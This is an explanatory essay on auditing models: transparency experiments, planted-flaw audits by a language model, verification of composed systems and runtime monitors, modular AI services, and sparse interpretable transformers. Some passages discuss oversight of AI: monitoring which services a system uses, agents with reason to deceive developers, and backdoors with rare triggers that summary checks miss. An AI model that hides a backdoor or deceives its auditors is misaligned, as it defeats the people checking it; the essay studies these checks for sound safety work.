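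The last two apartments tested whether people would catch a large mistake. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature formula prices it at $1,516,000, including $1,050,000 for the bathrooms. An invented apartment has no true price, but this prediction is almost certainly far too high. Participants who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's prediction than those who did not, so they corrected the mistake less.

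The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. The evidence from this apartment is mixed. The distance between participants' estimates and the model's prediction did not differ significantly between the groups, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report that participants with a clear model estimated the actual price less accurately. Participants with no model did better on this apartment than those with one.

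The table shows how much less people corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment when they could see the coefficients. The differences are in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Reduction in correction with a clear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | 0.34 |
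| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before seeing the model | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message about the unusual layout | 0.00 (not significant) |

These effects are small to moderate. Transparency accounts for about 0.9% of the variation between participants in the first experiment and 2.9% in the second. Still, the effects are in the opposite direction from what the researchers had expected.

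### Why would seeing the coefficients hurt?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that participants were too busy with the numbers to notice the odd apartment. A second possibility is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have already seen. In the first two experiments, participants could see their own guess of the model's prediction while they estimated the price. Those with the clear two-feature model guessed its prediction well, which gave them a high anchor. Those with a black box seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower than it actually predicted and had a more sensible anchor.

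In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model. They later saw their first estimate next to the model's prediction and could revise the estimate. The disadvantage of the clear model disappeared. This fits both explanations, because participants had a chance to notice the layout before the coefficients could distract them, and their anchor no longer depended on the model.

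The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice. If someone first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and changes the estimate to $900,000, they have moved half the distance, so their "weight of advice" is 0.5. On average, people gave similar weight to the predictions of the clear two-feature model and the black-box eight-feature model. Labelling the black box a "human expert" did not significantly change the weight people gave it.

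To separate the two explanations, the fourth experiment dropped the step in which participants guessed the model's prediction. Without that anchor, people with a clear model still corrected less than people with a black-box model. Half of the participants also saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take this into account. The warning led people to correct more, and the difference between clear and black-box models was no longer significant.

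This supports the information-overload account but does not prove it. The coefficients might instead have made the high price look justified, because participants could see where each dollar came from. A message telling people to consider the layout would counteract that effect too. The experiments did not track what participants looked at or how they reasoned.

### Reviewing a model and judging a prediction

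The two bodies of evidence are compatible because the tasks are different. A doctor reviewing the pneumonia model looks for a relationship that makes no medical sense, and can see that relationship in a graph. A participant judging the three-bathroom apartment needs to notice something strange about the apartment itself. The clue is the number of bedrooms, which isn't an input to the two-feature model, so studying the coefficients draws attention away from it.

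Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the trap apartments after seeing from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the coefficients helped the researchers look for weaknesses in the whole model, but it hindered people who were judging one price at a time.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) makes a similar distinction between domain experts, who check a model's reasoning, and end users, who decide whether to trust or override an output. An audit before deployment is closer to checking the model's reasoning. If a system's safety depends on staff catching bad predictions in daily use, the apartment experiments suggest asking them for their own judgement, or warning them about unusual cases, before showing them how the model works.

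Expertise and time might also explain part of the contrast. The apartment studies tested only laypeople on one kind of model, and the pneumonia researchers could study theirs for as long as they liked. But expertise doesn't reliably prevent mistakes. The 2021 version of the apartment paper cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists over-trusted and misused two interpretability tools, one of which displays additive models like the pneumonia model.

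### An automated auditor without access to the internals

A direct test would give one group of experts a readable model and a comparable group an opaque model with the same planted faults, then count the faults each group found. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted faults in both kinds of model, but their auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, and it had access only to the models' predictions. The experiment therefore tests how much an auditor can find without reading the model.

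Liu and Yang used data from a large stroke trial to train logistic regressions, additive models similar to the pneumonia model, ensembles of decision trees, and neural networks. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies and added 8 clean models. Some flaws reversed the effect of a known risk factor, much like the asthma error. Others made the model underestimate the risk for a group of patients or put an implausible step in the risk curve.

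The auditor examined each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, including all 18 runs on flawed neural networks. All three misses were on one logistic regression, where the planted reversal was the smallest of its kind. An error like the asthma one can therefore be found in a network with 25 inputs if someone systematically varies them. However, the prompt named the three types of problem to look for, and a short script written to detect them found all 24 flaws. The result is weaker evidence about whether an auditor would find the unknown faults that worried the pneumonia researchers.

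False alarms were a bigger problem, and readability did not prevent them. The auditor reported an average of 1.5 problems per run on the logistic regressions, 4.1 on the neural networks, 19.0 on the tree ensembles and 22.5 on the additive models. The graphs of these additive models have many small steps, which the auditor listed. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real steps that were too small to pass, but 15% of all checkable reports described something that a later analysis could not find in the model.

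A person reading the pneumonia graphs has a similar difficulty with the jump at age 86, which could be a fault, a fact about how doctors treat older patients, or noise. Liu and Yang also asked the auditor to list unexpected relationships in the clean models, and checked them on patients who joined the trial later. Only 68 of the 601 relationships (11%) held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. An expert who edits a model when a graph looks surprising, or leaves it alone when a plausible explanation comes to mind, would need new data to know which decisions were right.

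## Does a system built from readable parts stay readable?

Doctors can review the pneumonia model one graph at a time because the model adds its terms together. What each graph contributes to the risk score doesn't depend on the other graphs. Many systems instead require an input to pass several tests, combine the votes of many small models, or feed the output of one part into the next. An auditor can understand every part of such a system and still not know what the whole system does.

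### Two tests and an exact sum

Suppose an input is a selection from the six numbers 3, 34, 4, 12, 5 and 2. Two simple linear models test the selection. One accepts it if the selected numbers add up to at most 9, and the other if they add up to at least 9. The system accepts a selection only if both tests do, much as a set of Python checks passes a response only if every check does.

An auditor can easily tell whether each test accepts anything. Selecting nothing gives 0, which passes the first test, and selecting everything gives 60, which passes the second. The whole system accepts only a sum of exactly 9, which two of the 64 possible selections have (4 + 5 and 3 + 4 + 2). If both tests use 13 instead of 9, the first accepts 16 selections and the second accepts the other 48, so the system accepts nothing. An auditor cannot discover this by studying either test alone.

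Deciding whether the system accepts any input is the subset-sum problem, the problem of determining whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to a given target. The problem is NP-complete, but it is hard in practice only when the list is long and the numbers have many digits. If the numbers are small, the auditor can list the reachable totals, as with the lender's scorecard. With a thousand numbers of 300 digits each, no known method is sure to finish in a practical amount of time.

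### When many simple models vote

In an ensemble, several models vote on each input, and the majority or a weighted majority decides. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compare ensembles with the single models that make them up. They use the four questions that Barceló and colleagues asked about single models and add a fifth, computing a feature's Shapley value, which is its share of the credit for a decision. It is the average change in the expected output when the feature's value becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known.

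| Question | One tree | Trees voting | One linear model | Linear models voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | polynomial time | coNP-complete | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient set? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| What is the smallest change that flips the decision? | polynomial time | NP-complete | polynomial time | NP-complete |
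| How many completions keep the decision? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| What is a feature's Shapley value? | polynomial time | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

On the first four questions, the ensembles fall into the same classes as multilayer networks. By this measure, a forest of readable trees is no easier to analyze than a neural network. Combining neural networks adds no such difficulty, because several networks placed side by side, with a final layer that counts their votes, form a single network.

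For a single linear model, the last two questions are hard only if the weights have very many digits, but Bassan and colleagues show that for ensembles of linear models both are #P-hard even when the weights are small whole numbers.

All five questions stay just as hard when every part is limited to a constant size, whether the parts are trees, linear models or networks. For example, take 100 tiny trees, each of which votes yes only for one particular combination of values of three features, and add 99 trees that always vote yes. The ensemble accepts an input whenever at least one of the 100 trees votes yes. A person can read any of these trees in seconds, but to know whether the ensemble accepts every input, the auditor has to work out whether every input matches at least one of the 100 combinations. For an arbitrary number of trees, this problem is coNP-complete.

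Using fewer linear models does not help much either. Two are enough to make it hard to check whether a set is sufficient or to find the smallest change. The proof reverses the subset-sum example. One model votes yes if the sum is below the target, the other votes yes if it is above, and a tie counts as a yes, so the ensemble rejects only selections that sum exactly to the target. With the six numbers above and a target of 9, it accepts 62 of the 64 selections. Checking whether it accepts all of them means solving the subset-sum problem. The hardness proof for finding the smallest sufficient set uses five linear models.

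A small number of trees is much easier to audit. Every input reaches one leaf in each tree, so the auditor can go through all combinations of leaves, discard the contradictory ones, and count the votes for the rest. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly, but thirty such trees have 10⁶⁰. If the number of trees is fixed, this approach answers four of the five questions in polynomial time. The fifth, finding the smallest sufficient set, is NP-hard even for one tree, but the auditor can quickly find a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped.

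Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when interpretability is a priority. This is good advice for an auditor with a computer, but a person reading without one may find a deep tree harder to follow than a shallow one. The hardness results, like those for neural networks, describe the worst case. Researchers translate questions about tree ensembles into logic problems and give them to general-purpose solvers, which often solve them far faster than the worst case would suggest.

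### Chaining promises

Engineers who build systems from parts often use assume-guarantee reasoning. For each part, they state a property that its output will have if its input meets a condition. If any output with the first part's guaranteed property also meets the second part's condition, the two guarantees combine into one about the pair, and nobody has to analyze the whole system at once.

In the usual notation, ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that any system that contains part M and satisfies assumption A also has property P. The simplest rule is:

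from ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, infer ⟨true, M₁ and M₂ together, P⟩

The word "true" means that no assumption is needed. A grader for math answers could have two such parts. M₂, the extractor, is a few lines of code that copy the contents of the last answer box in a response. M₁, the comparer, accepts the copied text only if it matches the answer on file. The comparer guarantees that the grader accepts only right answers, assuming the copied text is the response's final answer. The extractor meets this assumption if every response puts its final answer in the last box, which the developer can require. The auditor then has to prove only two short claims.

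If a language model replaces the extractor so that the grader can also handle responses without a box, the comparer's guarantee still holds, but it depends on the model finding the right answer. Nobody knows an exact condition under which the model always does so, and "the response is clearly written" is too vague for a proof. The auditor can only test the model on a sample of responses, which gives an estimate instead of a proof.

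### A taxiing aircraft

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem in an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A 24-layer neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A controller, a short list of if-then rules, uses the two estimates to steer the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

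The researchers modelled the controller and the aircraft's movements in discrete steps, with three positions and three headings in the simplest version. They used a model-checking program to confirm that the aircraft stays safe if the network's estimates are always right. They then computed the weakest assumption about the estimates that still guarantees safety, meaning one that rules out no more than necessary.

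Some wrong estimates are harmless. If the aircraft is to the right of the centre line and pointing further right, it has to turn left. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left, and only one of the three is accurate. The aircraft's manufacturer can use such results to decide what the network needs to get right.

The remaining step is to prove that the network meets the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues call this infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the changing light precisely. Instead, they turn the assumption into a monitor that checks the estimates while the aircraft is moving and aborts when a sequence of them could lead to danger. Because the monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, it has to be stricter than the original assumption. In the simplest version, it still has only 7 states, compared with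 99 for the controller and aircraft together.

With the monitor, the safety guarantee holds in the model however bad the network is. But the monitor sometimes aborts, and the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly if the network is more accurate. The approach also needs a safe way to stop, which is easier to provide for an aircraft on the ground than for one in the air.

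In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk instead of ruling it out. They measured how often TaxiNet gives each estimate for each true position and combined these frequencies with a model of the controller and the aircraft. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

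The table shows the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line over two stretches of 20 steps each. In every case, the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and pointing straight ahead.

| Lighting | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
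| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

The controller is the same in every row, so reading its rules would not tell an auditor whether the risk is 3% or 55%. The order of the two stretches also matters, probably because the aircraft leaves a dark stretch in a worse position and starts the next one from there. Pooling the images makes the risk estimate far too high for a bright taxiway and far too low for a dark one. The estimates depend on the images being typical of what the camera will see, so an auditor concerned about fog or snow would need more data.

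### The case for modular AI

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that even very advanced AI can be a collection of services, each built for a limited task such as translation or engineering design. Developing new services would itself be one of the services. He calls this model "comprehensive AI services" and contrasts it with a single general-purpose agent that modifies itself.

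Drexler accepts that the components may remain opaque, but he argues that a modular structure offers other ways to test and control the system. Developers can test a component separately, without worrying that it belongs to an agent with a reason to deceive them. They can reuse components that have proved reliable, and have independent systems review each other's work. An auditor can also monitor which services a system uses. It is normal for a system that organises food production to use a food delivery service, but its use of a service for synthesising neurotoxins should raise an alarm. The TaxiNet monitor similarly checks the estimates that pass between the parts, not what happens inside the network.

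Drexler concedes that some combinations of stable components could behave in unexpected and harmful ways. He thinks developers can learn to avoid these combinations, and that doing so is easier than controlling a self-modifying agent. He may be right, and that would be a reason to choose modular systems over such agents, but it does not show that testing the components is enough.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Drexler overlooked foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Its author had the impression from Drexler's report that developers would train a separate model for each task. If services share a foundation model, independent review becomes less reliable, because the service reviewing a design may have the same blind spots as the one that produced it. Drexler considers diversity among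 AI systems essential for independent checks.

### When language models work together

Developers now build multi-agent systems, in which several language models divide up a task and send each other messages. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises a study by Cemri and colleagues, who annotated more than 1,600 records of these systems running and identified 14 types of failure. Some are failures of communication or coordination between agents. Others happen because no agent checks an output properly, so an error passes down the chain. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes agents that overwrite each other's context, get stuck in unproductive loops or forget earlier constraints, even when nobody is attacking the system. It also cites evidence that chaining agents often improves reliability only slightly.

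*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) concludes that a system of safe agents is not necessarily safe. One reason is that agents can be bad at judging each other's competence and may accept flawed information uncritically. In assume-guarantee terms, each agent assumes something about its input that no other agent has guaranteed. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) proposes the stronger hypothesis that even perfectly aligned models can fail together if feedback between them and the structure of the network dominate their behavior. The failures that Cemri and colleagues catalogued do not test this hypothesis, because the agents were far from perfect.

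It can also be hard to tell whether interaction caused a failure. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. They agree that checks on individual agents may miss some failures, but warn that researchers can easily attribute a failure to interaction just because it occurred in a multi-agent system. An agent that passes on a false claim might have made the same mistake alone, and an ordinary test of that agent could then have caught it. Agents usually write to each other in plain language, so an auditor with a full record of the messages can look for the one where the error first appeared, then run the agent that sent it by itself on the same input to see whether it repeats the error.

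## How much capability does inspectability cost?

A readable model is of little use to a hospital or a lender if it predicts much worse than an opaque one. On tables of meaningful data, such as patient records or credit histories, readable models often lose little accuracy and sometimes none. For language, the loss is still very large. Some researchers now argue that ordinary language models are more readable than people usually think. If so, developers might avoid part of that loss.

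### The case against explaining black boxes

Developers who want both accuracy and transparency often keep an opaque model and add an explanation of it, usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that they should instead build a model people can read directly.

Her main objection is that such explanations must sometimes be wrong. If the simple model always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it misdescribes the original in the other 10%, and the person relying on it doesn't know which cases those are.

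An explanation can also predict the right output for the wrong reason. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A linear model could give weight to race because race correlates with nonlinear effects that the model can't represent. Even if Rudin is right, the scores may still treat groups unequally, which an auditor can test from the outputs alone.

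Some explanations leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. Rudin shows two almost identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a transverse flute.

Rudin also describes practical errors that a simpler model would avoid. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which people enter by hand. If they mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. If each form had only two entries, about 2% would. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to account for it themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. In a transparent model, they could see the omission at once.

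According to Rudin, three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program that courts use. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by searching for the best short list. Rudin thinks courts still use COMPAS because of commercial incentives, since it is hard to charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

### Why a simple model often exists

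Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or debt. The usual theoretical argument for it relies on the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose error is within a small margin of the best:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here F is the class of models being considered, L is the error, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and ε is the margin. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

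A large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Suppose a lender's most accurate linear score gives five features weights of 5.3, 2.8, 2.1, 0.9 and 1.2, and accuracy hardly changes if every weight moves by up to half a point. Rounding a weight to the nearest whole number moves it by at most half a point, so the Rashomon set includes the rounded weights 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which make up the scorecard from the earlier examples. If accuracy had dropped as soon as a weight moved by 0.05, the set might have contained no whole-number scorecard.

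The same reasoning applies to other classes of models. If simple models are scattered throughout a more complex class, and the region of nearly best models is wider than the gaps between the simple ones, at least one simple model must lie inside the region. The argument can fail if the simple models are clustered in one part of the class, or if the region is large for a trivial reason. For example, renumbering the hidden nodes of a neural network gives a different list of weights but exactly the same predictions, so counting these copies makes the region larger without making it more likely to contain a simple model.

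Noise in the outcomes tends to enlarge the set of models with nearly the same accuracy. When two people with identical records behave differently, no model can predict both correctly from those records. Once a model has captured the main patterns, a more complex one can be only slightly more accurate. Predicting reoffending seems to be like this, unlike recognising objects in photographs, where the right label is rarely in doubt but depends on the pixels in a complicated way.

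Equally accurate models can treat individuals very differently. An auditor who knows that the Rashomon set is large can ask the developer for a model that is just as accurate but easier to read, or fairer to some group. A developer can also choose a model from the set that suits its own interests.

### How large is the gap on real data?

Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and accounting records for cables from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers improved performance much more by reading the models, correcting the problems they noticed in the data, and retraining. Their most accurate predictors were sparse models with meaningful features.

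A comparison on a fixed dataset does not measure this benefit, so it may exaggerate how much performance is lost by using an interpretable model. Rudin also criticises a widely copied chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart has no numbers on its axes and is not based on data.

The measured performance gap between readable and opaque models depends heavily on which readable model is tested. In the pneumonia project of the 1990s, logistic regression performed far worse than the neural networks. The additive model that Caruana and colleagues trained two decades later reached an AUROC of about 0.86, slightly above a random forest, in which many decision trees vote. On a larger dataset about hospital readmissions, their additive model reached 0.78, as did boosted trees, an ensemble in which each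 new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. Logistic regression reached 0.75. In these cases, most of the apparent loss in performance from using a readable model came from forcing each feature's effect to be a straight line.

Opaque models for tables are still improving. TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables, can make predictions about a new table without further training. In 2025 its developers reported that, on tables of up to 10,000 rows, it beat boosted trees tuned for four hours. They scaled their headline scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. Such scores are reasonable for ranking methods, but they do not show how much accuracy a lender or hospital would lose by using a readable model.

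Rudin allows that some high-stakes application might require a complete black box, but she had not yet found one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. These fields mostly have tabular data and noisy outcomes, so her experience is weak evidence about images or text. A study of consumer lending suggests that it isn't conclusive even for tables.

### When a ban on complex models backfires

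Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, consider a regulator who oversees a lender. The lender chooses a prediction function, and its goals differ slightly from the regulator's. For example, it might care less about unequal approval rates or about losses in a recession. The regulator cannot take in a whole complex model and sees only a summary, a linear regression on a few key variables.

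The regulator could require the lender to use models simple enough to be fully transparent, or it could allow complex models and set conditions on the summary. Blattner and colleagues show that banning complex models can be the better policy only when the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe in simple terms than the disagreement between the regulator and the lender.

A simplified version with squared errors shows why. Let p be the regulator's ideal prediction function and let a be the lender's. For any function g, let S(g) be the function closest to g that uses only the few variables in the summary, and let ‖g‖² be the average of g² over all applicants.

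- Under a ban, the regulator sees everything and can insist on S(p), the best simple version of its ideal. Its loss is ‖p − S(p)‖², the part of the ideal model that is too complex for a simple one.
- If the regulator allows complex models whose summary matches S(p), the lender follows the regulator on everything in the summary and its own preferences on everything else. The regulator's loss is ‖(a − p) − S(a − p)‖², the part of the disagreement that the summary misses.

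Suppose the regulator loses 20 units to error with a ban and 10 units to the lender's preferences with no rules. The ban is then worse than no regulation. If the summary captures 60% of the disagreement, setting conditions on the summary reduces the loss from 10 units to 4. If the disagreement were 60 units instead, the summary would miss 24, and the ban, with a loss of 20, would be better.

The choice of variables for the summary can change this result. Many explanation tools choose the variables that best describe the model's average behaviour. Blattner and colleagues call these agnostic explainers and instead recommend targeted explainers, which choose the variables most closely related to the disagreement. If a targeted summary captures 90% of the 60 units, it misses only 6, and the ban is again the worse policy.

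They tested these ideas on credit bureau data, using boosted trees trained on more than 200,000 borrowers with over 500 features each. In one application, the regulator wanted to reduce the gap in approval rates between minority and non-minority applicants.

| Rule for the lender | Difference in approval rates |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 percentage points |
| Simple linear model only | 3.5 points |
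| Complex model, agnostic explainer | 0.9 points |
| Complex model, targeted explainer | close to zero |

The simple model also predicted repayment considerably worse than the regulated complex models, which still predicted it well. So both the lender and the regulator were better off with a complex model. In a second application, the regulator cared about how the credit score would perform in a bad economy. Complex models with suitable conditions again did better than the simple one, in both good and bad economies.

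This evidence goes against a general rule favouring simple models, though the simple model here was a linear regression on a few variables. An additive model with dozens of graphs might have closed much of the accuracy gap, as it did for the hospital data. A regulator could probably review such a model too, but it would take longer.

Rudin's objection to explanations is weaker here, because the regulator is using the summary to limit an average difference between groups, not to learn how the model reasons. She suggests calling such explanations "summary statistics" of a model's predictions, and a summary statistic is enough for this purpose. However, the method requires the regulator to know roughly where the lender's interests differ from its own. It would offer little protection against a backdoor, because a rare trigger hardly affects any average.

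### A measured price in chess

Chess programs offer an unusually clean comparison because developers can play two versions against each other thousands of times. Stockfish, a leading open-source program, looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. Until 2020, it calculated each score with hand-written terms for features such as material, king safety and pawn structure. The developers then added a small neural network with about ten million weights as an alternative way to score positions, and kept the rest of the program almost unchanged.

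In the project's own test matches, the version with the network was about 90 points stronger on the Elo scale, the standard rating scale in chess. With that lead, the stronger side should score about 63% of the available points. Both versions were far stronger than any human. The developers later removed the hand-written evaluation entirely.

Even this evaluation was only partly readable. A chess player could understand each term, but the terms interacted, and the developers had used automated testing to tune the hundreds of numbers in them. Nobody could predict the score of a complicated position by thinking about it.

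### Language models with most weights set to zero

For language, no readable alternative performs nearly as well as a large network, so researchers have tried to train networks that are easier to read. Researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers to predict Python code while forcing almost all of the weights to be zero. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections, whereas a neuron in an ordinary network receives input from thousands of others, too many for a person to keep track of.

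The training procedure is ordinary, except that after each step it keeps only the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps shrinks gradually, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand remains.

The researchers then looked for the part of the network responsible for a given task. Each of their roughly 20 tasks is a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A pruning procedure removes as many nodes as possible while keeping the error on the task below a fixed limit. It removes a node by replacing its activation with its average value, so the node no longer carries information about the particular input. The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights between them form a circuit, whose size is the number of those weights.

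The researchers compared sparse models with ordinary ("dense") models that had the same pretraining loss, meaning that they predicted text equally well overall. The circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller.

The string-closing circuit is small enough to describe in full. A Python string can open with a single or double quotation mark, but it has to close with the same kind. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. The circuit still does the task when the rest of the network is removed, and the network fails at the task without the circuit.

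Studying a circuit can also reveal a weakness before anyone has seen the model fail. To decide how many brackets should close a list, one model detects opening brackets and averages the signal over the preceding text. That average falls as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would miscount in long lists, and it did. An auditor who tested only short lists would have missed the error.

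These models take roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because computer chips are designed to multiply full matrices. At a given size, making a model sparser gives it simpler circuits but makes it worse at predicting text. Making the model larger can improve both, but the researchers did not manage to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while preserving interpretability. Qwen2.5-7B, the grader from the earlier examples, has more than a hundred times as many.

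Another option is to make activations sparse. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model in which only the most strongly activated neurons take part in processing each token (a word or piece of a word). In its readability test, a language model generated a description of a neuron from the text that most activated it, then used only that description to predict which of 20 new examples would activate the neuron. Half of them did, so chance accuracy was 50%. Accuracy averaged 86.6% over 100 neurons, a relative improvement of 43% over a dense model with the same loss, which implies that the dense model scored about 61%. The readable neurons included one for planning verbs such as "brainstorm" and one for the moral at the end of a story.

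### Can individual weights be explained?

A circuit explains how a network does one task that researchers chose in advance. A weight in that circuit might do something else on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore tests whether a short description can specify when a single weight matters across all the kinds of text a model was trained on.

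They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. From those places, a language model wrote up to 100 candidate rules, each a short Python function that predicts whether the weight matters at a given point in a text. One rule might pick out speech verbs.

A good rule should cover most of the places where the weight matters, and the weight should make little difference elsewhere. Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply reduces the increase to 0.009, the rule misses 10%. The score is the smaller of the percentage recovered and 100% minus the percentage missed. Here those are 80% and 90%, so the rule scores 80%. The pass mark is 75%, and a rule fails automatically if it applies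 to more than half of all positions in the text.

The best rule for each weight then had to pass the test on text that the language model had not seen. A stricter version required the rule's average score over ten new text samples to be reliably above the pass mark.

| Model | Weights that passed on new text | Weights that passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
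| Sparse model, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, trained on the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero, which need no explanation. A conference abstract of the work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, matching the figures from the easier test. The gap is much wider on the stricter test. On both tests, most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no adequate description.

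The weights with the largest effects were easier to explain, and in the sparse models about a quarter of them passed the stricter test. This is encouraging for an auditor who wants to know what a model usually does, but less so for one looking for a backdoor. Weights that matter only when a rare phrase appears would have almost no effect on ordinary text, so the test would group them with the small-effect weights, where a high score can occur by chance. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

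### Are large networks readable already?

Researchers trained sparse models mainly because they believed that the neurons of dense models cannot be interpreted individually. According to the theory of superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a combination of neurons. Each neuron therefore helps represent several unrelated concepts.

Two neurons can store three concepts in this way. Each concept is an arrow of length 1 in a plane whose axes are the two neurons, and the three arrows are 120 degrees apart. The network measures how strongly a concept is present by how far the current activation points along that concept's arrow. If only the first concept is present, it measures 1 for that concept and −0.5 for the other two. A ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so the result is exactly right. If the first two concepts are present,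 each measures only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. But a person studying one neuron sees it respond to several concepts that may be unrelated.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition is mostly the wrong explanation. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped propose the theory. One of the field's best-known examples is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shapes.

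He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one function and gains related ones during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final functions look unrelated unless you have seen the steps between them.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, almost none of the original model's neurons were easy to interpret, while 99–100% of the improved model's neurons were. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of a particular kind, rather than mixing unrelated ones. If the theory of superposition were right, the smaller networks should have mixed more unrelated concepts because they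 had less room.

He gives preliminary figures for one language model, Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he treats each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that the numbers depend on how much weak activations count and on what counts as one thing.

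In a 2023 project at OpenAI, by comparison, Cammarata's team could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. As thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, the 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models as well as different methods. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison. When Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The network had not changed, so better tools or a looser standard must account for the whole increase.

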